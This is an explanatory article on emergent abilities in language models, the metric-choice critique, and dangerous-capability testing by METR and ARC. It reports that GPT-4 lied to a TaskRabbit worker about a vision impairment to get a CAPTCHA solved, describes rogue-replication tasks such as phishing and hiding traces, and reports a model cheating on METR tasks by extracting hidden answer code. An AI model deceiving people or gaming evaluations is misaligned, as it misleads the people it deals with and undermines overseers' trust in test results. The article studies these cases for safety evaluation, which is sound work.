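# Dangerous-capability evaluation after emergent abilities were attributed to metric choice

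## What emergent abilities are and how dangerous capabilities are tested

In research on large language models, an emergent ability is one that a large model has and smaller models of the same kind lack. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that enables severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers connected the two subjects in 2022. If abilities appear without warning as models grow, nobody can know what a new model can do until somebody tests it, and some of its new abilities may be harmful. The strength of this argument depends heavily on what "without warning" means.

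### Scale, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and researchers average this over a large body of text. If the model gave that token a probability of one in ten, the loss is 2.3, and if it gave one in two, the loss is 0.69.

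Scale means three things at once: the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the computation spent on training, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along a simple curve as any of the three grows, so long as the other two do not hold it back. For model size the curve is

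L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. These are small gains at great cost, but they are regular ones, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Later work replaced the exact numbers. The general picture has lasted, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a few percent per doubling of model or data.

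A developer can therefore train some cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and predict roughly what loss a far more expensive model will reach before paying to train it. The line does not show what the expensive model will be able to do.

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The standard example is adding numbers. OpenAI trained its GPT-3 models in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced them, includes ten arithmetic tasks with 2,000 random problems each. The researchers put a few solved problems in the prompt, asked for the next answer, and counted it as correct only if every digit was right. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time and scored below 10% on every harder task. The largest scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition.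 It probably hadn't memorized the answers, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) contrasts GPT-3's results on three-digit addition with the scaling laws. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters get these sums right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy is 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Accuracy therefore rises tenfold over that last step, while the Kaplan formula, extrapolated well beyond the model sizes it was fitted to, predicts that the loss falls by about 18%.

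Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, called it paradoxical that developers can predict a model's loss but not its specific abilities. They argue that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly, much as tomorrow's weather is harder to forecast than the seasonal average. Their other examples vary in strength. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing earns 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. That gain is large, but it came with a very large increase in size. The share of a Google model's computer programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% as the model doubled in size, which looks more like a steepening trend than a sudden jump.

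They added that abilities can also be missed for a reason unrelated to curves. A language model accepts any input, so a finished model can have a whole area of competence that nobody notices until someone happens to type the right request.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it. They borrowed the idea from physics, where a gradual change in one quantity can produce a change of kind, as when cooling water turns to ice. In their survey, arithmetic appears at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in LaMDA, a Google model family. They acknowledge that the critical scale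 is not fixed for a given task, since one 62-billion-parameter model beat chance on 14 tasks where models more than twice its size had not. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that academic papers use Wei and colleagues' definition more than any other.

### Sharpness, unpredictability and surprise

People read more into the one-line definition than it states. A skill that improved a little with every increase in model size would also meet it, because the skill would be missing from small models and present in large ones. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point and notes that the 2022 paper's argument also depends on abilities appearing suddenly and unpredictably. In practice, people use the word "emergent" to make three different claims.

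Sharpness is the claim that a score rises from near chance to high over a small increase in scale. Unpredictability from smaller models is the claim that results on those models do not show when a larger one will gain the ability. Forecaster surprise is the claim that people, including developers, have failed to foresee what new models could do. Because this third claim is about people rather than models and measurements, surprise can appear or disappear without any change in how the models behave. CSET cites the forecasting contests of Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which researchers predicting in 2021 badly underestimated what models would score in 2022. A year later, the forecasts were much better.

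Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a developer tests four sizes of model on some task, with these invented scores:

| The only claim that holds | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1,000 billion | Why the others fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0% | 0% | 2% | 90% | The smaller models gave the right answers steadily more probability, and the developer used that trend to forecast the jump |
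| Unpredictability from smaller models | 10% | 14% | 18% | 35% | The rise is gradual; nothing in the earlier results showed the bend, but forecasters who distrusted the trend had allowed for anything from 20% to 50% |
| Forecaster surprise | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | The scores lie on a straight line, which most forecasters never drew; they guessed 42% |

Real cases tend to involve several of these claims at once, which is probably why people treat them as one. One test in the survey by Wei and colleagues asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its makers suspected the model's design or training objective, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. The score jumped, results from smaller models had not suggested it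 would, and capable people had drawn the wrong conclusion from the earlier failure. "Despite trying to expect surprises, I'm surprised at the things these models can do," one researcher said in Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023).

The three claims have different consequences for safety. Sharpness shortens the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the full ability. Unpredictability means that testing a small model cannot show that a large one lacks the ability. Forecaster surprise is a reason to test even where performance improves smoothly, because the people in charge may not have looked at the curve.

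*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, April 2023) argued that the jumps came from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. In its account, all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look sudden, while partial credit shows the same outputs improving smoothly and predictably. This seemed to matter for safety because emergent abilities had served as a warning that a larger model might acquire dangerous skills without notice, whereas smooth improvement can be anticipated. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine, in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), that the transition "is much more predictable than people give it credit for". Some readers went further. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the new paper had left the 2022 one "debunked by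 rigorous statistical analysis". Nobody in the dispute denied that large models can do things small ones cannot.

### One evaluation from threat to decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a harm and works back to a test. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual process. Specialists describe how a catastrophe might happen and what currently stops people from causing it. Developers then look for tasks that would show whether a model removes that obstacle. If the obstacle to a biological attack is laboratory skill, the test may be whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. The cheapest approach is to check that a new model scores below an older one already judged safe. The most expensive is to have novices act out much of the threat scenario, some with the model and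 some without, and compare how far they get.

A developer uses the result of a dangerous-capability test to apply its frontier safety framework, which is its published policy on severe risks. The framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place.

A full example comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own and takes no payment from developers for doing so. In November 2025 it published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. METR considered two threats. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, which could set off a runaway improvement in capabilities. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI can obtain money and computers, keep itself running and evade shutdown.

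Neither can be tried out safely, so METR used 170 tasks as a stand-in. The tasks are mostly in software and range from very short actions to research problems that take an expert many hours. METR had paid skilled people to do most of them and timed their work.

METR then worked on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A low score is weak evidence of inability if the test setup limited the model. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest token budget up to then, and found little improvement beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent, but the model did worse with it than with METR's. METR read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and it asked OpenAI to confirm that nobody had suppressed relevant abilities or withheld a technique that would raise the score. METR said it could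 not verify OpenAI's assurances.

The score was a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes successfully half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate at different lengths. This model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a margin of error from 75 minutes to almost six hours. GPT-5, released that August, had reached 2 hours 17 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the new model's horizon drops to about 30 minutes.

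To judge danger from that result, METR estimated what OpenAI might have six months later. It projected past growth forward on pessimistic assumptions, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours. METR judged that 20 hours would not be dangerous, partly because a team that checks all of the AI's code cannot work ten times faster if checking takes more than a tenth of the time that writing the code would have taken. It also drew on experience that agents do worse in messy real settings than on tidy tests. METR relied on argued judgement and set no single number that the model had to stay below.

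METR concluded that further development along the existing trend posed low risk from either threat. METR had no power to approve or block anything, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

The reasoning depends heavily on a smooth trend. METR wrote that agents had so far improved "somewhat smoothly", but that it could not rule out a break in the trend from a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing power. In this instance, METR was using dangerous-capability testing to make a prediction, although people had defended such testing by arguing that abilities are unpredictable.

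In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported. This already exceeded the worst case projected for April, although that projection was about OpenAI's models, so the result does not refute it.

By June, the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. When METR (2026) ran its tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's normal rule, gives a horizon of about 11 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The same choice had changed the November result only from 2 hours 42 minutes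 to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR treated none of the June figures as a robust measurement. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

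## What the first arguments for dangerous-capability testing rested on

METR's use of a trend line in 2025 had a precedent in the spring and summer of 2023, when the first advocates of dangerous-capability testing wanted developers to forecast a new model's abilities from weaker ones. They also warned that the forecasts might fail. Sudden jumps in ability were only one of their reasons for testing, and some advocates hardly used that one.

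### The test of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published the following March, describes at length what they found. More than 50 experts took part, including ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), dated 17 March, covers the team's work on both GPT-4 and Anthropic's model, Claude.

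ARC tested GPT-4 for what METR would later call rogue replication. It connected the model to a simple program that let the model run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then asked whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces of its activity. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to get a CAPTCHA solved (a puzzle websites use to keep programs out). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, reasoned that it should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

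GPT-4 was ineffective at the overall task. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

When OpenAI introduced the test, it said that new capabilities often emerge in more powerful models, but not that they emerge suddenly. Its reason for choosing this particular test didn't depend on scaling curves. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being shut down, so a capable system might seek resources and try to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is.

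The same report also contains a successful forecast of an ability. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. Before training ended, OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's pass rate, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and fitted this curve:

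−E[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

Here C is training computation, α and k are positive constants, and E is the average over the problems in a group. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%, which makes slow progress visible on problems that a model nearly always fails. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

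This was a smooth substitute for an all-or-nothing score, and OpenAI published it the month before Schaeffer and colleagues made their general case for such measures. OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because it could not estimate very low pass rates. This limitation matters a lot for dangerous abilities, because if small models never succeed at some step in making a weapon, there are no measurable pass rates to fit a curve to.

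OpenAI also said that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which models had been getting worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, whereas extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

### How far the policy papers relied on sudden jumps

Two papers then turned testing of this kind into a general programme. The first, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), has 21 authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. It starts from the observation, citing Ganguli and colleagues, that general-purpose AI systems have tended to show "new and hard-to-forecast capabilities", some of them harmful and unintended. It adds, citing Wei and colleagues, that developers often had not foreseen the new abilities. These claims are about unpredictability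 and surprise, so the argument works just as well if the abilities arrive gradually.

Some of what Shevlane and colleagues propose works better if abilities improve gradually with scale. They recommend that before a large training run, developers test weaker models, try to forecast the results of the planned run, and delay or shrink it if the forecast looks bad. They also want the tests to span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can follow progress toward a danger threshold. Neither measure would help much with an ability that gave no sign of itself beforehand. They return to emergence in their list of limitations, where they say that some abilities appear only at greater scale, which makes forecasting from small models much harder. If the metric critique is right, this limitation is less serious.

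Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues committed much more openly to the claim that capabilities can improve sharply in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), which argues for government regulation of the most capable models. The first of the three problems it sets out is the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". They wrote that specific capabilities can improve "quite suddenly" and gave modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. They noted that this was debated and discussed the debate in an appendix.

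One of the two replies to Schaeffer and colleagues in the appendix is that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as how often a self-driving car crashes or whether the answer to a sum is right. This is true, but it doesn't show that such measures are unpredictable. OpenAI had already forecast one of them, the HumanEval pass rate, from a smooth curve.

The other reply is better. Even if some smooth measure would have predicted the real outcome, the forecaster has to pick it beforehand from many candidates. For example, a wrong answer in arithmetic could count as "less wrong" because it is numerically close, or because it comes from one mistaken operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing. The two choices can give different forecasts. OpenAI's result shows that a good choice is sometimes possible, but it was for programming problems that small models could already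 solve occasionally, and nobody had shown the same for planning an attack. Safety researchers later based much of their restated argument on this kind of point.

### Who had read the critique

The dates do not fit well with an account in which dangerous-capability testing was first justified by the sudden emergence of abilities, lost that justification in April 2023, and continued anyway.

ARC's test came first. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded which GPT-3 models were publicly available on 15 March 2023, two days before ARC's notice, so the work overlapped and neither group could have been responding to the other. Shevlane and colleagues had discussed their paper at an event in February, and they last record consulting a web page on 26 April. Their paper came out a few weeks after Schaeffer and colleagues' critique and does not cite it, and they had probably settled their argument before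 they could read it.

Anderljung and colleagues had read the objection and answered it in print by the November 2023 revision of their paper at the latest. Seven people co-wrote both policy papers, so at least some of the group behind the first soon knew of the objection. Company safety frameworks began to appear only in September 2023.

The word "kept" accurately describes the practice of testing a finished model directly, which existed before the critique and continued after it. People built the rest of the programme either without knowing of the critique or after disagreeing with it, so the word describes that work poorly. It is fair to criticise Anderljung and colleagues for leaving sudden improvement in the main text, with a figure to illustrate it, and putting the serious discussion at the back.

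### Reasons that do not depend on scale

Both papers discuss at length abilities that people discover in an existing model, which Shevlane and colleagues call capability overhang. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that the same model did much better on some problems when prompted to work through them step by step. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers have to release a model to a million people before they discover some of what it can do.

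Customers can also change what a model can do by fine-tuning it on new data or connecting it to a search engine. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available. One of OpenAI's testers had already given GPT-4 a literature search, a molecule search, a web search, a tool for planning chemical syntheses and a check on whether a compound was for sale. With these, the tester found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, chosen as a harmless starting point. OpenAI noted that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Because of such additions, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly after release, for example every three months.

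Other reasons for testing concern what happens after a model is released. Users find ways around safeguards. Running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse it than could have built it. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on public websites. A developer cannot take a model back once copies have spread like this, which is a strong reason to test for dangerous abilities before release.

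Shevlane and colleagues also compare AI to food, drugs, cars and airliners. Governments rely on risk assessment for these, and AI regulators would need a comparable way to examine a particular product. This argument for testing does not depend on AI capabilities being unpredictable.

### The argument in eight premises

Together, these texts support the conclusion that developers should test every frontier model for dangerous abilities both before and after release. The table lists the premises separately and shows how each is affected if abilities never rise sharply, and if results from smaller models predict what larger ones can do.

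| | Premise | If abilities do not rise sharply | If smaller models predict larger ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general-purpose model with certain abilities could enable severe harm, through misuse or its own actions | Stands | Stands |
| 2 | Developers can produce such abilities without trying to | Stands | Stands, though they could see them coming |
| 3 | An ability can go from absent to strong over a small increase in scale | Falls | Can stand, since a jump may be predictable |
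| 4 | Tests on smaller models do not reliably show what a larger one will be able to do | Stands, since a gradual curve can still bend | Falls |
| 5 | A finished model can have abilities that nobody has looked for | Stands | Stands, since a forecast covers only the tasks someone chose |
| 6 | New prompts, fine-tuning and tools can add abilities later | Stands | Mostly stands, since the forecast would have to cover these too |
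| 7 | After release, safeguards can fail and copies can spread beyond recall | Stands | Stands |
| 8 | People deciding on training and release need evidence about the model in question | Stands | Weaker, since a good forecast would be part of that evidence |

Four of the argument's premises separately support the claim that nobody knows what a model can do without testing it. These are that abilities can jump suddenly, that forecasts are unreliable, that abilities can go unnoticed, and that later additions can change what a model can do. Only the premise about sudden jumps depends on sharpness, and the argument holds without it because any of the other three is enough to support the claim.

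Even perfect forecasting would not end testing, because forecasting a dangerous ability requires someone to design a test for it, run the test on smaller models, and check the prediction on the large one. But a developer could reasonably test less. If a forecasting method with a good record predicted that a new model would fall far below a threshold, it would make little sense to pay for an expensive trial with human novices.

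In 2023, there was also little evidence tying the surviving premises to danger. Step-by-step prompting had improved reasoning in general, and the leukaemia drug was a stand-in for a dangerous compound. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that existing models did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety, so every argument from past surprises to future weapons relied on analogy. This included the argument from sudden emergence, whose examples were word puzzles and arithmetic.

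Proposals for regulation depend most on unpredictability. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to cover models that could have dangerous abilities, before anyone had shown that they did, partly because nobody could reliably predict which models would. They suggested that regulators might use training computation as a rough proxy, with 10^26 FLOPs as a possible threshold, and considered requiring a government licence to develop such models. If developers could predict abilities well from small models, regulators could apply these rules to far fewer training runs. Part of the case for licensing development would remain, because someone could steal a model before its developer releases it.

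Their proposal to avoid large jumps between models is affected in the opposite way. Standards could cap each new model's training computation at some multiple of what was used for the largest model known to be safe. Such a cap limits how much more dangerous the next model can be if abilities rise gradually, but it protects people much less if they rise sharply, because even a small permitted increase could take a model from harmless to dangerous.

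## The mathematics and the re-scored benchmarks behind the metric explanation

How much a cap on training computation would protect people depends partly on whether the jumps that researchers plotted in 2022 came from the models or from the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that they came from the scoring. They gave a short derivation showing how steady improvement can look like a jump, and ran three sets of tests, on GPT-3 models, published benchmark results, and small image networks they trained themselves.

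### From falling loss to a jump in accuracy

The derivation starts from the scaling laws. Suppose a model's loss per token on some task falls as a power of its size:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant, and α is negative, so loss shrinks as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this curve as an illustration and do not need its exact form. Since the loss on a token is −log p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token is

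p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N / c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long, and the researcher counts it as right only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L · (N / c)^α)

The same arithmetic applies to any task whose steps must all succeed. The table shows the results for four levels of reliability.

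| Success per step | Loss per step | All 5 steps right | All 50 steps right | Expected errors in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 33% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 59% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 77% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of errors, but both models' 50-step scores look like zero on a graph. The 50-step score then climbs from 8% to 61% when per-step accuracy rises only four points, from 0.95 to 0.99. Someone who saw only the 50-step scores would think that the first three models could hardly do the task and the fourth had learned it.

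In the formula, multiplying the answer length L by ten has the same effect as shrinking every model by some fixed factor, so a longer answer moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without changing its shape. At any length, loss has to fall about 22-fold to raise exact match from 10% to 90%. How sudden the rise looks depends on how fast loss on the task falls as models grow.

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. For that to happen, the loss on the answers has to fall about 11-fold while the model grows 13-fold. A power law through those two points gives an accuracy of about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, which agrees with the measured scores of under 1%, so a smooth curve can reproduce the jump. But loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly over the same range, and nobody could have predicted the fall on sums from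 the general scaling law. The derivation explains why accuracy looks flat and then steep, but it takes the speed of improvement on each task as given.

### Partial credit

Schaeffer and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing score with token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Ignoring additions and deletions, its expected value is

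edit distance(N) ≈ L · (1 − p(N))

This is the last column of the table, where the four models make 10, 5, 2.5 and 0.5 errors. The number of errors falls with every improvement in the model, even when the exact-match score stays at zero.

Multiple-choice questions need a different treatment, because the answer may be a single token, which leaves nothing to multiply. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option more probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. If four successive models give the correct option on a two-option question probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51, their grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1 (lower is better), falls from 0.49 to 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24, so it falls least at the step where the grade changes from 0 to 1.

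*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states this in general form. If an underlying score rises with the logarithm of scale and a benchmark reports only whether that score has passed a threshold, the benchmark result jumps although the score does not. The argument is incomplete for whole benchmarks, which average over many questions. If scores on these questions cross the threshold at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. The average jumps only if scores on many questions cross at about the same size, and the threshold alone doesn't explain why they would.

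### Small tests

Schaeffer and colleagues also attributed apparent emergence to having too few test questions. A test with 100 questions cannot record a success rate between 0% and 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, as for the 50-step task with a 0.90 chance of success per step, the model fails all 100 questions about 61% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the chance of no successes drops below 1%. If the chance of success per step is 0.80, a researcher would need about 70,000 attempts to expect one success.

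Zero successes in 100 attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%, and a model that gets 93% of individual steps right will complete a 50-step task about 3% of the time.

A third cause is too few large models. If a developer trains one model at each tenfold increase in size, a rise spread over the whole interval looks like a step on the graph.

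### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

The first tests used the four GPT-3 models that the public could query in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues asked them to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They predicted that changing the metric would make improvement with model size smooth, that adding test questions would reveal that small models sometimes succeed, and that longer answers would worsen accuracy geometrically but edit distance only in rough proportion to length.

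All three predictions held. With exact match, the models showed the familiar jump in accuracy on answers of four or five digits. The same outputs, re-scored by edit distance, improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance on exact match too.

This is good evidence that the small models were making progress that exact match did not register. It is weaker evidence about the shape of that progress, because there were only four model sizes, and a sudden change could go unseen in the 26-fold gap between the last two.

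Berti and colleagues raise further objections in their survey. The edit-distance curves for some answer lengths are visibly irregular. Edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic, because a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 has made a one-token error but is wrong by 7,000. The graph showing that small models beat chance has a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes the curve look gentle even though accuracy rises from under 10% to nearly 100% over the last stretch.

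The complaint about the axis is only partly fair. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula predicts that steep rise, and a logarithmic axis is the natural way to check whether very low scores match its predictions. But Berti and colleagues are right that "qualitatively matches" is a judgement made by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test. They are also right that the rise in accuracy remains. For anyone who needs correct sums, the largest model still succeeds where the others fail.

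### The search through BIG-Bench

In the second set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps across BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks compiled, according to Quanta Magazine, by 450 researchers. Most of the models were private, so the team worked from published scores. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under every reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the metric should cluster under a few metrics.

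To find candidates they used a formula from BIG-Bench's creators:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst one. A model family that gains most of its improvement in one step gets a high number, because its typical step is small compared with its total improvement.

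Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's task designers preferred, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. The formula behind that count can only suggest a jump, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, had annotated by hand. These abilities fell under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of those, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of them.

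The concentration of jumps under two metrics is striking, but the 92% figure means little unless we know how often BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics. If most tasks used them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, so a real jump would have shown up under the others too. That helps, but they are arguing about the collection as a whole, not comparing metrics task by task.

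The cutoff also affects which results count as emergent. According to Berti and colleagues, a result needed an emergence score above 100. They give the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call this a jump, but its emergence score is only 8.5. If the first three models had scored 0%, 0.5% and 1%, and the last 86%, the emergence score would be 172. The emergence score depends mainly on how flat performance is before the rise, so a strict cutoff excludes abilities that improve a little and then a lot.

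Schaeffer and colleagues compared the metrics directly using Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. They took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade and re-scored the outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is the cleanest result in the BIG-Bench analysis because only the metric changed. But it covers only three tasks, by Berti and colleagues' count, and one model family.

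Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, someone who looks through every combination will probably find a few sudden rises that are just noise. They put the number of combinations at around a million. Their own figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough to support the warning.

### Jumps made to order in image models

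Researchers had not reported sudden abilities in image models, so in the third set of tests Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce some by changing only the scoring.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images that a network rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff. For certain cutoffs, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild images all at once. The researchers produced a similar jump in networks that classify handwritten characters by
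 counting a group of images as correct only if the network classified every image in it correctly. Miranda told AIhub that this was an interventional experiment, in which they changed one variable and showed that it caused the effect.

The experiment proves that a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models, since some of those could have another cause and look the same on a graph. Schaeffer and colleagues later made their claim more cautious. In the caption to the main figure of their May 2023 preprint, they concluded that researchers' choice of metrics creates emergent abilities. In the final version, which kept the same title, they changed the caption to conclude that this choice can explain the observation. They also wrote in that version that large language models may display emergent abilities, and that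 only "some previously claimed emergent abilities" appear to be mirages.

### When errors are not independent

The multiplication in the formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that this is not true, but defended the assumption because the results still resemble the published jumps. In an appendix, they also treat the error rate as constant, which they call empirically false, and describe one step as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry".

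That step replaces an average of products with a product of averages, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right overall, with 99% on easy problems and 91% on an equal number of hard ones. The formula predicts 8% success over 50 steps, but the true figure is about 31%, almost all of it from the easy problems.

Later work on AI agents has found departures from independent errors in both directions. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that require a series of calls to other software. The models completed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20, excluding chains that no model passed. Across all the 20-subtask chains, the success rate was 33 percentage points higher than it would be if errors were independent. Part of this difference may come from the benchmark's design, because the final grade depends on only some of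 the earlier subtasks.

On other tasks, accuracy falls faster with length than the formula predicts. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models repeated one simple operation many times, and accuracy dropped more steeply than exponential decay because earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the product of step probabilities as only a baseline. An agent that notices its mistakes and recovers will do better than this baseline, but mistakes also make further mistakes more likely. In one set of repeated runs, the chance that a call strayed from the expected path was 22.7 percentage points higher when the previous call had strayed.

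This means that raising a per-step success rate to a power does not reliably forecast success on a long task. It does not support the idea that the jumps were sudden changes inside the models.

### A smooth curve can still be hard to forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the re-scored curves as smooth, continuous and predictable, usually in one breath. The third property does not follow from the other two. Taking logarithms of the exact-match formula gives

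log(exact match) = −L · loss

so any error in the forecast of loss gets multiplied by the length of the task. Suppose a developer expects the next model to get 95% of steps right, and it gets 97%. On a five-step task, success is 86% where the developer expected 77%. On a 50-step task it is 22% against an expected 8%. The per-step forecast was good by most standards, and the forecast of what the model can actually do was wrong by a factor of almost three.

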